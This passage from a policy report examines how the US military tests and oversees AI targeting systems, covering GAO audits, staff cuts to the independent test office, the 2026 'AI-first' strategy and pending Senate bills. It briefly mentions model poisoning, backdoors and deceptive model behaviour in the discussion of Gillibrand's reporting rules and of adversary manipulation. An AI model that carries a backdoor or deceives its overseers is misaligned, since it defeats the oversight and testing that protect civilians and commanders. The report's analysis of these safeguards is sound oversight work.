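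Fast reporting can prevent many repeat accidents. Suppose 20 platoons would each have this accident once in a month, evenly spaced at one every day and a half. If a warning reaches every platoon six days after the first accident, about five accidents happen, instead of the 20 that would happen if each platoon learned only from its own mistakes.

Kwik presents the framework as a proposed best practice, not a binding legal duty, at least on a narrow reading of the law. He acknowledges that it can't remove all uncertainty and that it assumes armies act in good faith and have already met their duties to test systems and take precautions. Many of the practices already exist in military doctrine, but it is difficult to get units to follow them consistently during a war.

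The good-faith assumption is the weakest point. Once a failure is reported, the next one is foreseeable, and commanders can be blamed if they carry on. Commanders who worry about this have a reason not to investigate too closely. The process also depends on somebody recognising that an accident happened. In Kwik's second example, the army learns what went wrong from a non-governmental organisation's report after a month of use.

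The Minab strike, as the press has described it, would not count as a genuine accident in Kwik's sense, because Kwik lists outdated intelligence among the systemic flaws that armies have sometimes passed off as accidents. Someone had apparently recorded the crucial fact seven years before the strike, but it did not reach the relevant database despite repeated reviews. More assessment would have helped only if someone had been responsible for acting on the results.

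## How far does current practice meet the rules?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a rare outside review of how closely the Pentagon follows its own principles. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked officials in 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's output after deployment.

### Ten projects out of 378

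GAO compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets, which the deputy secretary of defense set out in a May 2021 memo. The tenets were meant to put the 2020 ethical principles into practice, and they call for measures including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Eisner reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are "not a department instruction". A project can therefore neglect them without breaking a rule.

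The 10 organisations included the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Some of the projects were of the kind that matters most here, such as automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives both sides of most of the answers:

| Subject | Answers from the 10 officials |
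|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

A competent team should find risks in a weapon or targeting tool, so finding none is more worrying than finding some. Four officials said their teams had found none, which is a concern unless their projects had barely started. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, which may also explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring.

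The answer about requirements affects testing most directly, because testers judge a system against its requirements. One criterion in Directive 3000.09 is whether a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements". If nobody has written a requirement that investigators be able to reconstruct the software's output, a system that keeps no usable record can still pass every test.

GAO warns that its sample can't show how common these problems are. The Pentagon's AI office counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO didn't pick its 10 projects at random, and even in a random sample, three answers out of 10 would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The officials were also describing projects they worked on, and they couldn't report faults they didn't know about.

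The survey closed on 14 August 2025, five months before the Pentagon adopted its present AI strategy, so the answers provide little evidence of how the push for speed has affected testing since. GAO did update its project descriptions until March 2026.

### Three people for ten jobs

GAO's findings about the central office don't depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised 10 posts in the division that helps the rest of the department apply the tenets. By February 2026 the division had filled three, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department still hadn't finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI by April 2026.

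The council meant to coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that during the gap, the Air Force was setting up its own oversight and had trouble finding out what other parts of the department were doing. The council has since met again, but it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it must meet.

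Some obstacles are more practical. The Marine Corps told GAO that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work is done. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Auditors face the same problem of vendor access.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage in the responsible AI division. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI. One of these was to set a timetable for defining who belongs to the AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to finish assigning job codes by September 2026, but GAO had received no update by September 2025.

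The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations in an email. By 22 October it had carried out neither, but only eight days had passed since publication. It didn't answer NPR's question about when it would carry them out.

A 2025 Pentagon guidebook for developmental testers acknowledges that no established standards exist for testing a system against the five ethical principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two competent testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same drone without either breaking a rule. One might accept it as traceable because its design documents are complete. The other might try to reconstruct 20 of its past detections from the stored data and fail it because only 12 could be reconstructed.

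### Late testers and a smaller test office

Weapon testing in general has problems that predate the tenets. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. They also use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product updated with data from the real one. Digital threads link the product's data from design onwards.

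The Pentagon's policies for software and for urgent purchases reflect some of this, but the policies for its two main procurement routes, which account for most of its weapons spending, mostly don't. GAO also found this gap in planning documents from selected weapon programmes.

For AI, involving testers late is probably the most harmful part, because their access to training data and parameters depends on the contract. GAO therefore wants testers to contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy, which comes before the contract.

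GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation would have had the Navy's testers set out in an agreement how they would get continuing feedback from users. The Navy plans instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to testing meetings. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, with target dates from the end of 2026 to January 2028.

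In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its support from contractors, of whom it had used about 80. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding weapons quickly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

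The official argument has some force, because the services' own test organisations run most operational tests, and those tests continue. But the director's office approves test plans, judges the results independently and reports them to Congress, and it has less reason than any other part of the system to want a weapon to pass. With 173 programmes on the oversight list in 2026, an office of 46 people, including the director, would have almost four programmes per person. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

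### The 2026 push for speed

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force. The strategy also changed the Pentagon's definition of responsible AI, which, according to GAO, now requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The 2021 tenets mainly covered what the department should check, while the new wording covers what a vendor may forbid, which was the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

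Two other measures in the strategy affect testing more directly. One is a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. On its face, this power is broad, because Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are the department's own orders. American policy on the legal review of weapons is also set largely by departmental orders, although a waiver could not suspend the laws of war themselves. The board can't waive the two testing statutes in Title 10, but many cheap drones and most software fall outside them. There appears to be no public list of the requirements the board has waived.

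The other measure is the goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The security checks have to fit into the same 30 days, and whether there is time for a proper test as well depends on how much the testers have prepared. For the test of 300 intelligence summaries described earlier, if experts have already agreed on the decisive facts in each file and need 20 minutes to score a summary, the scoring takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. To build the test from scratch, someone first has to read 9,000 reports. At five minutes each, that takes 750 hours, almost 19 working weeks. A unit with a ready-made test for one narrow task could test properly within the deadline, but one that starts from nothing would have to hire a large team or skip most of the work.

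National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June order that also called for a new version of Directive 3000.09, extends the push to the intelligence agencies. The memorandum calls for both "rigorous" testing and fewer "unnecessary barriers", so officials with deadlines to meet will decide which tests are unnecessary.

### Is delay the greater danger?

In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He called staffing and committee cycles that take months or years "unacceptable".

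GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. If soldiers wait a year for software that would have spotted a disguised missile launcher, or told a tractor from a tank more reliably than a tired crew, some people die who would otherwise have lived. An enemy who changes camouflage every few weeks can also make a carefully tested classifier obsolete before it reaches the front.

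How long an army should test a system before using it depends heavily on how soon it would notice a bad one. Suppose crews misidentify 20 of the 1,000 vehicles they see in a month, and new software should reduce this to 10. During a three-month test, crews would make 30 mistakes that the software would have prevented. But suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the software has a hidden fault, which the test would catch. With the fault, the software misidentifies 100 vehicles a month, 80 more than crews do now. Skipping the test then prevents 27 mistakes on average (0.9 × 30), but adds an average of 8 for every month in which nobody notices the fault (0.1 × 80). Skipping it therefore reduces mistakes on average only if the army would notice the fault within about 3.4 months.

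The case for speed therefore depends on good monitoring in the field, and three of the 10 officials GAO surveyed couldn't say whether their system would have it. The calculation also understates the risk of the untested system, because it assumes no enemy exploits the fault.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute reject the premise of the race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that the strict limits on acceptable risk for defence systems date from the Cold War arms race, when engineers first worked them out for nuclear systems. It argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of a new race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, and that the resulting race to the bottom harms American security. On this account, a model that an adversary can poison or manipulate is a weakness even if the army gets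 it early.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself justifies lower standards. It is less helpful to a unit whose classifier has to change every month, because reactors and missiles changed slowly enough for long assessments. Khlaaf and West want AI to meet the established thresholds, but nobody has yet shown how to do that within weeks for a model that engineers keep retraining.

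GAO's findings suggest that programmes can often avoid choosing between speed and testing. The companies it studied test early and often because this is faster than discovering a fault at the end. Its 2026 assessment recommends that programmes start with mature technology to deliver sooner. Neither approach involves fewer tests. A bad accident can also erase the time saved by testing less, for example if a mistaken strike led an ally to close its bases to American forces, as Senator Gallego fears.

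### What Congress may require

Several members of Congress want to turn the department's own rules into law, which would prevent a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements from waiving them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S.4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a third version on 10 June in its draft of the annual defence bill.

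| | S.4697 (Schiff) | S.4656 (Gillibrand) | Committee's defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting | Autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets or merges intelligence for lethal strikes | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Hostile testing | Red-team assessment in official guidance; cyber tests every quarter | Adversarial conditions "where feasible" | Realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries |
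| Records | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions | Logs and retention sufficient for an investigation | Target data and logic |
| Incidents | Central repository | Reports from contractors within 72 hours or seven days | Repository that includes near misses |

S.4697 comes closest to requiring the decision records an investigator needs. Records would have to be "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance", and a named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. A weapon would also need secure logging before the three senior officials could approve it for fielding. Testing would have to include realistic civilian activity, but a test of whether operators have enough time to reject a suggestion would remain optional, even though human approval is the safeguard officials rely on most.

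Under the bill, an uncrewed weapon that loses its link must not select and attack anything an operator hasn't already selected. The attack drone in the red team's exercise, which flew into a tractor after its link went down, would not have met this rule. But the rule would also let an enemy with a jammer stop any drone designed to find its own targets, and the Pentagon would surely object.

Schiff's bill refers to the ethical principles and the 2022 plan "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the 2026 strategy's new definition of responsible AI would not apply. The bill sets no error rate, but it would require the Pentagon's AI office to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, which would fill the gap acknowledged in the guidebook.

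Its enforcement is severe on paper. The defense secretary would have to review every covered weapon in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that he or she couldn't certify as compliant. However, the same section provides for a justification, "if any", for continued use while engineers repair the system, and another section requires regular reports on non-compliant weapons still in the field. The drafters would need to settle whether non-compliant weapons must be withdrawn immediately or can stay in use during repairs. The secretary would also be certifying the department's own work.

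The bill's main weakness is its narrow coverage. Most of its requirements exclude systems that aren't weapons or whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. Maven could therefore be exempt, however much it influences a strike. S.4656 would cover Maven because it treats AI support for lethal targeting, including target recommendation, as "high-consequence". Before deployment, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system had undergone realistic tests and a legal review, and that a list of known failure modes, adequate logs and a monitoring plan were in place. The same requirement would apply to the language models that Manual 5000.101 leaves out.

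The Pentagon would have some room for interpretation, since each of these steps applies "as appropriate to the application". It would normally notify Congress of a new category of high-consequence AI 15 days before its first use, but in extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours afterwards.

Gillibrand's bill would also require suppliers of advanced general-purpose models to report stolen parameters, poisoned data or tampering with a system prompt within 72 hours, and a backdoor or behaviour such as deception within seven days. These reports would help an auditor who can only send queries to a hosted model. The bill would ban autonomous weapons apart from a few kinds, such as systems that defend against incoming attacks and engage only equipment. Congress could permit any other autonomous weapon only by passing a resolution that names it, and the permission would expire after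 three years. The ban is a much larger change than any testing rule, and it probably makes the bill harder to pass.

The committee's version had better prospects because its Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by Reed and Senator Chris Coons and endorses wider use of autonomous weapons. It would write the directive's senior review into law and make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon was asking to cut the budget of the director's office at the time.

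By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from both chambers have agreed on a compromise. Its title on research and testing has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of the office's annual reports, and an alternative testing route for some programmes. No heading in that title mentions the Senate committee's rules for AI weapons. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the rules, because last year's provisions on AI security were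 in a different title of the act.

Neither bill appears to have reached a vote in the full Senate. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, so committees would then be more receptive to the bills, but President Trump could still veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
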